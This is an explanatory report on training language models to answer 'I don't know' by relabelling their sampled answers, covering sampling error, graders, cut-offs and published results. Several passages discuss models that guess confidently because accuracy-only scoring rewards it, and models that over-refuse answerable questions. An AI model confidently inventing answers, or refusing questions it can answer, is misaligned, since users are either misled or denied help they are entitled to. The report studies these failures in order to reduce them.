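# Training language models to say "I don't know" by relabelling their sampled answers

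## Why language models guess, and what relabelling changes

Language models produce text by predicting what comes next, and many people use them to look up facts. When a model lacks a fact, it usually gives an answer anyway, in the same matter-of-fact tone it uses for correct answers. Researchers call a false statement presented as fact a *hallucination*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

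One remedy is to teach the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it cannot answer. These questions are hard to identify because they differ from one model to the next. In relabelling, developers find them by asking the model each training question several times and checking its answers. They then change the training data to match the results.

### How a model comes to answer questions

In *pre-training*, developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The model gets most of its factual knowledge at this stage. It can then continue text well, but it does not reliably answer questions. Yoav Goldberg (2023) notes in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that it may respond to a question with more questions, because questions often follow one another in written text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model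 further on questions, each paired with an answer called its *target*, which makes those answers more probable.

At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Sampling* means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Before each draw, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called *temperature*, and rescales the results to sum to one. With two candidates at 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature near zero means the more likely one is picked almost every time. At temperatures above zero, the model can give different answers to the same question.

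Chat models also refuse dangerous requests, such as those for instructions to make a weapon, but that is a separate skill and needs different data. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) explain that people decide what counts as harmful, and their decision can hold for every model, whereas what counts as unknown depends on the particular model. A set of "I don't know" examples made for one model will therefore mislabel questions for another. In this report, *refusal* means a reply given for lack of knowledge.

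### Targets the model cannot back up

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman attributed guessing to fine-tuning itself. According to The Decoder, he described a pre-trained model as holding a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a procedure for reading answers off that graph. Suppose the training set asks for the genre of Star Wars, with the target "Sci-Fi", and the graph already contains that fact. The model learns to output what it has. Now suppose the set asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the target "Solo", but the graph contains no such film. Although the target is correct, the model has nothing to read off, so it learns to supply a film title whenever someone asks for one.

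The people who write targets cannot see what is in the graph, so they cannot avoid such cases. Using another model to write the targets does not help either. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, then a popular shortcut, would learn to hallucinate more. Goldberg, who restates and extends the argument, notes that they may also learn to refuse questions that they could answer but ChatGPT could not. The forum post *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues more generally that a model becomes overconfident when it copies a demonstrator who knows more than it does, and underconfident when the demonstrator knows less.

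Goldberg also describes two things that can happen when a model is trained on an answer it does not know. It can memorise that question and answer, which does no harm but teaches it nothing about other questions, or it can generalise and learn to answer without knowledge. He concludes that supervised fine-tuning cannot produce truthful answers on its own and that reinforcement learning is needed. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and a scorer rates them, which discourages invented answers in the long run.

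Some readers of his post doubted that the graph stays fixed, since fine-tuning that changes all of a model's weights might add "Solo" to the stored facts, much as pre-training would. Another pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, where models with only supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than the pre-trained models and less than those also trained with reinforcement learning. A further reader replied that the figure pooled several model sizes, and that the advantage over reinforcement learning appeared only in the largest. So in 2023 the proposed mechanism was plausible, but there was some evidence against it. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) have since supported its central link by finding that a model's wrong answers tend to mirror the targets of the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data.

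Relabelling is compatible with most of this argument, but not with one premise. Goldberg says supervised fine-tuning must fail because "we don't know what the model knows". If repeated sampling gives a fair estimate of what the model knows, the builders can keep "Sci-Fi" as one target and write a refusal for the other. Schulman, however, thought supervised examples could show a model how to express uncertainty, but that it would need reinforcement learning to learn when to do so.

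### Scores that never reward a refusal

Kalai and colleagues trace the problem partly to before fine-tuning and partly to after it. They prove that pre-training produces errors even when the training text contains none. To do this, they turn a text generator into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid, and show that the generator's error rate is at least roughly twice the classifier's. This implies a minimum error rate for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

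That floor applies to pre-trained models, which mimic the distribution of their training text. It does not make hallucination inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, but Kalai and colleagues give a trivial counterexample, a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

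They argue that later training does not remove the guessing because of how tests are marked. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and refusing earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. For example, a model might know 60 answers out of 100 and guess a tenth of the rest correctly. If it always guesses, it gets 64 right and 36 wrong. If it refuses the 40 it does not know, it gets 60 right and none wrong, so it ranks lower on the leaderboard.

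Real models show the same pattern. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One model refused 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The other refused 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong, so it looks slightly better by accuracy alone. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for a refusal.

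Their proposal is to state the penalty in the question. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know", and a loss of t/(1−t) points for a mistake. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a mistake costs one point, at 0.75 three points, and at 0.9 nine. (The 2025 paper prints two points for 0.75, which does not fit its own formula.) With a one-point penalty, the model that always guesses drops from 64 to 28, while the one that refuses stays at 60.

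Penalties for wrong answers are old, and several national exams use them. Stating the penalty in each question and building it into mainstream tests is new. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model wins under some settings and a bold one under others, so no model is best in general. If the penalty is stated, one model can adjust to every threshold t, and testers can check whether it does by comparing its accuracy and error rates across values of t. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper published in *Nature* in May 2026, calls such tests "open rubric" evaluations.

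The arithmetic is hard to dispute, and a training experiment supports the claim that scoring shapes models this way. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward that treated refusals and wrong answers alike, and refusals soon fell almost to zero. Relabelling deals with Schulman's problem, but it doesn't change how answers are scored, and later training for accuracy alone could undo its effect.

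### Right answers, wrong answers and two kinds of refusal

When a model is allowed to refuse, each reply has one of four outcomes. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses four corresponding "knowledge quadrants" to compare training methods.

| Outcome | What the model does | Could it have answered correctly? | Quadrant in Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
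| Right answer | answers | yes | known known |
| Wrong answer | answers | no | unknown unknown |
| Justified refusal | refuses | no | known unknown |
| Over-refusal | refuses | yes | unknown known |

A tester who has the gold answer can recognise a right or wrong answer, but a justified refusal and an over-refusal look identical. Telling them apart takes evidence of what the model would have said, usually its answers from before the training. Filling in the third column also requires choosing a cut-off, because a question the model gets right three times in ten is not clearly a yes or a no.

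*Calibration* is agreement between the confidence a model expresses and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A model can be calibrated without knowing the answer. If it gave every day of the year a 1/365 chance of being Kalai's birthday, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Pre-training tends to produce fairly good calibration, and later stages can damage it. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less well afterwards.

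A model is *honest* if it says what it believes, and *truthful* if what it says is true. Yang and colleagues imagine a model whose training text named Abraham Lincoln as the first president of the United States. If it answers "Lincoln", it is honest but wrong. Relabelling checks a model's answers against a *gold answer*, the reference answer that comes with the question. This model would therefore fail on every try and receive a refusal as its target, although "I don't know" misreports what it has learned. Yang and colleagues accept this risk because they assume that, for general trivia, a wrong answer is more likely to be an invention than a settled false belief. Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. Cheng and colleagues describe an assistant that admits what it does not know as "truthful", while Yang and colleagues would call it honest.

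### One question, ten samples

Suppose the builders ask a model which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics, where the gold answer is St. Louis. They sample ten answers at a temperature above zero, and the model produces St. Louis three times, Chicago five times and Paris twice. A *grader*, which may be a simple text-matching rule or another model, compares each sample with the gold answer and marks the three St. Louis answers correct. The model's *expected accuracy* on the question is therefore 0.3.

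The builders then choose the target. If all ten samples had been wrong, the target would be a refusal. Because three were right, the choice depends on the cut-off, the expected accuracy below which the builders label a question unknown. Yang and colleagues set theirs at 0.1 in their main experiment, so they would count this question as known. The target would then be one of the model's own correct answers. Cheng and colleagues mostly required all ten samples to be right, so under their rule the target would be a refusal.

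Some versions keep all ten samples as separate training examples. Per-sample relabelling keeps the three correct answers and replaces the seven wrong ones with refusals, so the share of correct answers in the training data matches how often the model got the question right. Substitution replaces the seven wrong answers with "St. Louis", so the model trains on ten confident correct answers to a question it usually gets wrong. If Schulman was right, substitution brings back some of the guessing that the refusals were meant to prevent. Whichever version they use, developers repeat the process over thousands of questions and fine-tune the model on the result.

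Researchers developed the procedure in 2023. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) sorted training questions mainly by a single prediction each, and Yang and colleagues used ten samples per question instead. In early 2024, Cheng and colleagues added a stage that trains the model to prefer one reply over another. By 2026 relabelling had become a baseline. Wei and colleagues drew 256 samples per question, wrote a refusal only where every sample was wrong, and compared the resulting model with their reward-based method.

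## Sampling and grading the model's own answers

Relabelling starts by measuring the model's expected accuracy on each training question. Developers choose the questions, fix the prompt and sampling settings, draw k answers to each question from the model they are about to train, and grade the answers. Changing any of these steps can move a question between known and unknown, even if the model stays the same.

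### Questions, prompts and temperature

Yang and colleagues drew their questions from the TriviaQA training set, which has more than 70,000. They had the model answer at temperature zero, built a pool with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and sampled 8,000 questions from it. Because the pool depends on the model's answers, two models get different questions as well as different labels. Ambiguous questions can lead to grading errors. "Who won the gold medal in the Olympic fencing?" has a different answer for every year and event, so a model that names a real champion may still be marked wrong.

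The prompt can affect the labels more than the questions do. Yang and colleagues tested a small chat model, Qwen-Chat-7B, on TriviaQA with only the question as the prompt, and it got 44% accuracy. When they added a sentence allowing the model to decline, it stopped returning valid replies and accuracy fell to 1.5%. Anyone who sampled with the second prompt would have labelled almost every question unknown.

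*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), which introduces Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning, deals with a related problem. Its main model, Llama 3.2-3B, has only been pre-trained and does not reliably follow instructions, so each prompt begins with three solved examples. The researchers sampled five answers per question at temperature 0.7, with new examples for each answer, so that one unhelpful set could not decide the score.

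Temperature also changes the result. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers at temperature 1, and Wei and colleagues drew 256 at 0.6. Lowering the temperature can make the right answer more likely when the model's errors are scattered, and less likely when they all fall on one wrong answer. Suppose a question comes down to one token, and at temperature 1 the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and a single wrong answer 0.7. At temperature 0.6, the right answer falls to about 0.2. If the right answer instead starts at 0.2 and sixteen wrong ones have 0.05 each, the same change raises the right answer to 0.39.

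Wei and colleagues also set top-p to 0.9, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach 0.9. If the model assigns a 95% probability to one wrong answer and 5% to the right answer, the right answer will never appear, no matter how many samples they draw.

### Sampling error

Let p be the true rate of correct answers, meaning the share the model would get right over unlimited samples with the same prompt and settings. Expected accuracy estimates p from k samples, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/k). For p = 0.3, the standard error is about 0.14 with ten samples and 0.03 with 256. The model answered the question about the 1904 Olympics correctly in three of ten samples, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 7% to 65%.

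Questions with no correct sample matter most, since they receive the refusals. A single sample fails with probability 1 − p. The samples are independent draws, so the chance that all k fail is

(1 − p)^k.

| True rate p | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 90% | 85% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 60% | 44% | 4% | almost 0 |
| 0.10 | 59% | 35% | 19% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
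| 0.30 | 17% | 3% | 0.3% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Builders who draw ten samples will usually miss an answer that the model gives one time in twenty, but those who draw 256 will almost certainly see it.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, use the same formula in reverse. Their method is reward-based and draws sixteen answers to each question during training. If all k answers fail, they ask how high p could still be. Setting (1 − p)^k equal to 0.05 and solving gives

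p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

With any higher true rate, a run of k failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The published settings differ a great deal by this measure:

| Source | Samples per question | Temperature | Highest true rate that fits k failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* | 5 | 0.7 | 45% |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 26% |
| Huang and colleagues | 16 | 0.7 | 17% |
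| Wei and colleagues | 256 | 0.6 | 1.2% |

Five failures are weak evidence. They leave open the possibility that the model gets the question right nearly half the time.

Huang and colleagues also varied the number of samples. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of their labels rose from 78.4% with four samples to 89.7% with sixteen. On MATH, which is harder, it rose from 72.1% to 85.3%. They attribute the lower accuracy on MATH to its larger share of questions near the limit of the model's ability, where a few samples are often too few to label a question reliably.

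The number of doubtful labels therefore depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the model is asked 1,000 questions: 300 it never answers correctly, 200 it answers correctly 5% of the time, and 500 it answers correctly 70% of the time. With ten samples per question, about 420 questions would have no correct samples, including about 120 from the 5% group. With 256 samples, only the 300 would remain. The cut-off determines whether questions in the 5% group should get a refusal, but with ten samples, which of them get one depends on chance.

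The work of sampling and grading grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. For 8,000 questions, ten samples each means 80,000 replies, and 256 each means about two million. Developers who only need to know whether any sample is right can stop at the first correct one, which saves most of the work on easy questions but none on questions where every sample is wrong.

A method can also keep the uncertainty about the model's true rate of correct answers instead of reducing it to a single number. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another reward-based method, starts by treating every true rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After C right and W wrong answers, the updated belief is a Beta(1 + C, 1 + W) distribution. For example, ten wrong answers and no right ones give a 69% chance that the true rate is below 0.1.

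One way to measure accuracy is to count only the questions the model answers, leaving out refusals because they contain no answer to grade. Yang and colleagues divide the number of right answers by the number of replies, including refusals, which measures how often a user will get a right answer. If a model gives two right answers, one wrong answer and seven refusals, its accuracy is 0.67 by the first method and 0.2 by the second.

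### Grader errors and lucky guesses

Drawing more samples can do harm when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose the grader accepts 1% of wrong answers and the model does not know the answer. The chance that at least one of its k wrong answers passes is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 10% for ten samples and 92% for 256. If the builders write a refusal only where every sample fails, drawing 256 samples would remove most of the refusals they wanted.

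This assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent, which is too pessimistic for many questions. If the model answers "Chicago" 256 times, the grader will probably give the same verdict every time, and the risk stays near 1%. The risk gets closer to 92% when the model makes up a new answer each time. Setting the cut-off as a share of samples also helps, because a 1% error rate affects only two or three of 256 answers, far below a cut-off of one in ten.

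Graders also reject right answers. Cheng and colleagues mostly used a strict rule that all ten samples must be correct. If a grader wrongly rejected 1% of right answers, about a tenth of the questions that the model always gets right would fail this rule. More sampling won't fix rejections that repeat. For example, a text-matching rule that doesn't treat "Saint Louis" and "St. Louis" as the same will reject every reply whose spelling differs from the reference answer's.

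Even a perfect grader won't fix a bad gold answer. One TriviaQA item asks whether Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark, and its gold answer is "True". Yang and colleagues point out that there is no conclusive evidence either way. Their model denied that he was in several samples, and a grader that follows the gold answer has to mark each denial wrong.

A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing. If it picks evenly among four options, it is right 25% of the time and has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75^10) of being right at least once in ten tries. Requiring five correct answers out of ten would still count 8% of the questions it guesses on as known. Yang and colleagues found that models almost never refused to answer questions from MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, even when the prompt allowed them to.

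Models may not guess evenly, either. A model that always picks option C when unsure will get about a quarter of the questions it doesn't know right in all ten samples, so it will appear to know those answers. Shuffling the options between samples spreads its guesses evenly across the answers.

Open questions can have the same flaw. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* gives the example "Which genus contains more species: Fallopia or Nicandra?". Guessing at random between the two would produce at least one correct answer in five tries 97% of the time.

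### How much the choice of grader matters

The simplest grader is exact match, which accepts a reply only if it is identical to the gold answer. ROUGE measures the word overlap between the two, and replies that score above a chosen threshold are accepted. A language model can also be used to check whether the two answers mean the same thing.

Chat models tend to reply in whole sentences, so exact match is a poor way to grade them. Searching the reply for the gold answer allows for the extra words, but it would accept "It was Chicago, not St. Louis" when the gold answer is St. Louis. Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT first extract a short answer from the reply, or report that there was none, and then rate from 0 to 1 how well that answer agreed with the gold answer.

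*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* compares the three graders with a person who marked 500 replies to 100 questions from HaluEval, a general set, and MedQA, which contains medical exam questions. The researchers then used each grader to score their training questions, including a third set, SciQ, on school science. The last three columns give the share of questions where none of the five samples passed.

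| Grader | Agrees with person, HaluEval | Agrees with person, MedQA | No correct sample, HaluEval | No correct sample, MedQA | No correct sample, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 63.2% | 71.2% | 66.8% | 88.0% | 40.0% |
| ROUGE | 82.4% | 83.8% | 49.8% | 80.3% | 25.8% |
| Model judge | 93.4% | 93.8% | 47.7% | 67.3% | 14.4% |

On SciQ, exact match labels nearly three times as many questions "unknown" as the model judge does, given the same answers from the same model. Most of the difference arises because exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently. The judge was a fairly small model, Gemma-3 12B, prompted only for a yes or no on whether the two answers were semantically equivalent. For HaluEval, the prompt also included a paragraph containing the relevant facts, though the judge's agreement was just as high on MedQA without one.

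Only one person marked the replies, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. The researchers also chose the ROUGE thresholds to agree as closely as possible with that person, which biases the comparison in ROUGE's favour. The judge still disagreed with the person on more than 6% of replies. If half of those disagreements were wrong answers that the judge accepted, its rate of accepting wrong answers would be well above the 1% in the calculation above.

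The choice of grader also affects the trained model. The researchers trained three versions that differed only in the grader that supplied their labels. Each version could add an "I don't know" marker after its answer. On SciQ, the version trained on exact-match labels added the marker to 19.0% of its correct answers, while the version trained on judge labels added it to 3.7%. On MedQA, the figures were 49.3% and 21.6%. The same judge also graded the test answers, which probably helped the version trained on its labels, but that alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

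Wei and colleagues saw a more extreme result in reward-based training. When a model graded the answers during training, the trained model got 56.6% of the questions in one test right and 19.4% wrong. With a rule-based grader, the trained model got almost none right and 3.6% wrong, and refused the rest. If a grader rejects too many correct answers, the model is rarely rewarded for answering and learns to refuse. Switching between capable model graders made much less difference. When three of them graded the finished model's replies, its share of wrong answers ranged from 18.2% to 20.2%.

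### Labelling by agreement

Gold answers are costly to collect and sometimes wrong. Some researchers therefore label questions by how much the model's samples agree, on the theory that invented answers vary. An example from Yang and colleagues fits this theory. When they asked which conductor married one of the subjects of the film *Hilary and Jackie* (the answer is Daniel Barenboim), the model named Simon Rattle, Neville Marriner and Colin Davis in three separate samples.

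Zhang and colleagues built this idea into R-Tuning-U, a version of R-Tuning that draws ten answers at temperature 0.7 and computes their *entropy*, a measure of spread:

u = −Σ p(a|q) ln p(a|q).

The sum runs over the distinct answers a to the question q, and p(a|q) is the share of samples that gave answer a. For the Olympics question, p is 0.3 for St. Louis, 0.5 for Chicago and 0.2 for Paris, so the three terms are 0.36, 0.35 and 0.32, and u is 1.03. With ten samples, u is zero if all the answers are identical and ln 10, about 2.30, if they all differ. R-Tuning-U ranks the questions by u and marks the top half as unsure, regardless of how much the model knows.

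Entropy labels did better than labels from gold answers in eight of twelve comparisons. The comparisons used a score that is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Entropy labels did better in all six comparisons on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, but in only two of the six on MMLU. The method also depended on gold answers more than one would expect from its description. Entropy determined which questions to mark as unsure, but the training targets still contained the gold answers.

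Entropy over exact wording counts rewordings of the same answer as different answers. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". Ten such rewordings would get the highest possible entropy, although the model gave the same answer every time.

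*Semantic entropy* groups the samples by meaning first. A second model checks each pair of replies, and two replies go in the same group if each one implies the other in the context of the question. If group i holds |C_i| of the M samples, then

SE ≈ −Σ (|C_i|/M) log(|C_i|/M).

If three of the five Chicago replies read "Chicago" and two read "Chicago, Illinois", entropy over wording rises to 1.37, but semantic entropy stays at 1.03. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) uses both methods as baselines and gives one formula for them. They differ only in which answers count as the same.

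For each question, Tjandra and colleagues drew ten samples at temperature 1 to measure the entropy, and one more at 0.1 as the model's standard reply. If the entropy was above a threshold, the training target was "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, it was the standard reply. The training data therefore contained no gold answers, but they used gold answers to choose the threshold. They trained models with nine different thresholds and tested each model on held-out questions.

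The reported reduction in hallucination compared with the two R-Tuning methods was up to 30.1% when the model answered in full sentences and up to 8.7% for short answers. The measure counts lost correct answers as well as wrong ones, so a model could not score well by refusing everything. The larger gain for full sentences makes sense because their wording varies more.

Grouping by meaning does nothing about an error that the model repeats. Here are five possible sets of ten answers to the Olympics question:

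| Ten sampled answers | Expected accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis ten times | 1.0 | 0 |
| Chicago ten times | 0 | 0 |
| St. Louis five times, five different wrong cities | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| St. Louis three times, Chicago five times, Paris twice | 0.3 | 1.03 |
| Ten different wrong cities | 0 | 2.30 |

Entropy cannot separate the first row from the second. It also ranks the model that always says Chicago as more certain than the one that is right half the time, so a threshold between them would assign the refusal to the model that is sometimes right instead of the one that is always wrong. Under Tjandra and colleagues' method, the target for the second row would be "Chicago", and training would reinforce the mistake. Under R-Tuning-U, the target would be "St. Louis", an answer the model has never produced, followed by a statement that the model is sure.

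Models repeat some wrong answers often enough to make agreement between samples an imperfect sign of correctness. Huang and colleagues tested semantic entropy over sixteen samples on one of their trained models. When they compared a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer had the lower entropy about 84% of the time on GSM8K and 78% on MATH. Chance would give 50%, so agreement helps identify right answers, but in roughly one pair out of five the wrong answer's entropy was at least as low. In the *CalibraRL* experiments, Zhang and colleagues found many wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability above 0.8, and a model will often repeat such an answer when sampled again.

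However, a repeated "Chicago" may reflect a settled false belief, like "Lincoln" in Yang and colleagues' example. An entropy label would then match the model's confidence, but the user would still get a false answer.

### When the answer fails to appear

Even with many samples and a good grader, repeated failures do not show that the model lacks the fact. Yang and colleagues note that rewording a question can make a model fail where it would otherwise succeed, so they label questions and make no claim about the knowledge behind them. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* also distinguishes "not generated" from "not known", but treats the two alike for training. Varying the example questions makes this less risky, because the model has five different prompts in which to produce the fact, but the wording of the question itself never changes.

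A refusal is also poor evidence that the model could not have answered. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang and colleagues took questions that a Llama model had refused and sampled more replies to each. Among the replies that attempted an answer, accuracy was low for many questions, above one half for some, and close to 100% for others. The model had documents to consult, so some of its failures may have come from misreading them.

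A model can have all the facts it needs for a multi-step question and still make a mistake. Huang and colleagues had their trained model work through a problem, review its reasoning and give a final answer, all in one reply. It corrected 82 of 747 drafts with wrong conclusions and spoiled only 22 of 2,454 correct ones. Those 82 questions would have counted as failures if the model had stopped at its draft. Builders should therefore sample answers in the form the model will later use, because labels from short, direct replies can underestimate what it can answer when it has room to reason.

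## Deciding which questions count as unanswerable

Once every question has an expected accuracy, builders must choose the accuracy below which the model should refuse. To count a question as answerable, Wei and colleagues required only one right answer in 256 samples, Yang and colleagues required one in ten, and Cheng and colleagues, for simplicity, mostly required ten out of ten. Each choice amounts to a judgement about how much harm a wrong answer does, although none of the three groups presents it that way.

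### The break-even accuracy

Kalai and colleagues' proposal starts from a confidence threshold and derives the penalty. Builders choosing a cut-off can start from the penalty instead. If a right answer scores 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, a model that is right with probability p earns on average

p − λ(1 − p),

by answering, which beats a refusal when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The idea of such a threshold predates language models by decades. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) cites a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the best trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer, λ is 1 and the model should answer when it is right more than half the time. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives this threshold for a common scheme that gives +1 for a right answer, 0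 for abstaining and −1 for a mistake. If the penalty is four times the reward, the threshold is 0.8.

The break-even penalty for a wrong answer is λ = p/(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. The model got the 1904 Olympics question right three times in ten, so answering it is better than saying "I don't know" only if the penalty is less than 0.43 times the reward for a right answer.

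### The penalty each rule implies

Because samples vary, no labelling rule divides questions at one exact accuracy. A reasonable approximate cutoff is the accuracy p at which a question has an even chance of getting a refusal. Under the "no correct sample" rule, (1 − p)^k = 0.5, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/k). Under the "all ten correct" rule, p^10 = 0.5. Putting each p into the formula for λ gives the penalty at which that rule would make sense.

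| A question counts as known if | Samples | Accuracy with an even chance of refusal | Cost of an error, in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one sample is right | 256 | 0.27% | 0.003 |
| at least one sample is right | 10 | 6.7% | 0.07 |
| at least half are right | 10 | 45% | 0.8 |
| all are right | 10 | 93% | 14 |

Under the rule Wei and colleagues used, it takes about 370 wrong answers to offset one right answer, so errors hardly count. Cheng and colleagues' rule suits a setting where one wrong answer offsets fourteen right ones, which might be reasonable for questions about drug doses but seems severe for trivia.

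Rules that depend on "none" or "all" also change with the number of samples. Requiring every sample to be right implies a penalty of 14 with ten samples and about 370 with 256. A cut-off set as a share of correct samples is more stable. A cut-off of 0.1 implies a penalty of 0.07 with ten samples and 0.11 with 256.

The discussion of sampling error used 1,000 questions: 300 that the model never gets right, 200 it gets right 5% of the time and 500 it gets right 70% of the time. Suppose the model draws ten samples per question and, after training, answers only the questions labelled answerable. If one right sample is enough for that label, it answers about 580 questions and gets 354 right and 226 wrong. If the label requires at least five, it answers about 476 and gets 333 right and 143 wrong. If it requires all ten, the model answers about 14. With one point for each right answer and a one-point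 penalty for each wrong one, the three rules score about 128, 190 and 6. With a penalty of 0.07, the most lenient rule scores highest.

These figures assume that the finished model answers the way it did during sampling. Researchers usually test at temperature zero, where a model with an expected accuracy of 0.3 on a question will be right every time if its errors are scattered, and never if most of them fall on one wrong answer. The model should answer in the first case and say "I don't know" in the second, but the label is the same for both.

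Implied penalties also affect comparisons between methods. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a relabelling baseline with the 256-sample rule and compared it with models trained on the reward of +1, 0 and −1. The baseline's labels imply almost no penalty for errors, while the reward subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. Some of the difference in behaviour could therefore come from the different penalties rather than the training method.

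### Cheng and colleagues' "I don't know" dataset

Cheng and colleagues used TriviaQA questions to build the Idk dataset for Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model released in 2023. They used about 79,000 questions for training, about 8,800 for validation and 11,313 for testing. For each question, they sampled ten replies at temperature 1 and counted a reply as right if it contained the gold answer, a method that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA. If all ten replies were right, the target answer was one of them. Otherwise, it was a fixed refusal saying that the question was "beyond the scope of my knowledge" and that the model was not sure of the answer.

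They compared several ways of using these labels. The simplest was a prompt telling the untrained model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer, and another was supervised fine-tuning on the whole dataset. For preference training, they fine-tuned the model on half the data, sampled its replies to the other half and arranged them in pairs. The pairs ranked a right answer above a refusal on known questions, and a refusal above a wrong answer on unknown ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model directly on these pairs. Two other methods first used the pairs to train a scoring model. Best-of-ten used its scores to pick the best of ten replies, and PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, used them as the reward.

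Their main measure, the *truthful rate*, counts both right answers and justified refusals. They also tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and on ALCUNA, which asks about invented entities that no model can know. The last row is calculated from their labels. All figures are percentages of questions.

| Method | Right answers, TriviaQA | Justified refusals, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, Natural Questions | Refusals, ALCUNA |
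|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 | 61.5 | 91.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 | 69.9 | 98.0 |
| DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 | 66.5 | 98.1 |
| Best-of-ten | 38.4 | 40.6 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 98.3 |
| PPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 76.5 | 65.2 | 92.7 |
| Refusing everything | 0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 75.4 | 100 |

On TriviaQA, fine-tuning taught the model to refuse, and preference training recovered many of the right answers lost in fine-tuning. The transfer results are weaker than they look. All the trained models scored higher than the prompt on Natural Questions, but a model that refused every question would have scored higher still, because the strict cut-off labels three-quarters of that set unknown. The ALCUNA results also show little, because the model refused 92% of the questions with the prompt alone.

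The original model answered 45.05% of the TriviaQA test questions correctly ten times out of ten, and only these were labelled as known. Later work sometimes mistakenly quotes this figure as the model's accuracy. Yang and colleagues measured the same model's accuracy on TriviaQA at 69%, with a different grader and a slightly smaller test set.

The mistake makes relabelling look much better than it is. A model that never refuses has a truthful rate equal to its accuracy. If that rate is taken to be 45% before fine-tuning, fine-tuning appears to raise it by 30 points. If the real figure is near 69%, the gain is about six points, and the share of right answers fell from 69% to 29% while the share of wrong answers fell from about 31% to 6%. That trade is worth making if a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. But the labels imply a penalty of 14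 for a wrong answer, and at that penalty the fine-tuned model still answers too often. It was right on 83% of the questions it answered, and it would have needed 93% to do better than refusing everything.

### Moving the cut-off

Cheng and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0. As the cut-off rose, the model gave fewer right answers and more justified refusals, and its truthful rate kept improving. They concluded that a high cut-off helps a model distinguish questions it can answer from those it cannot.

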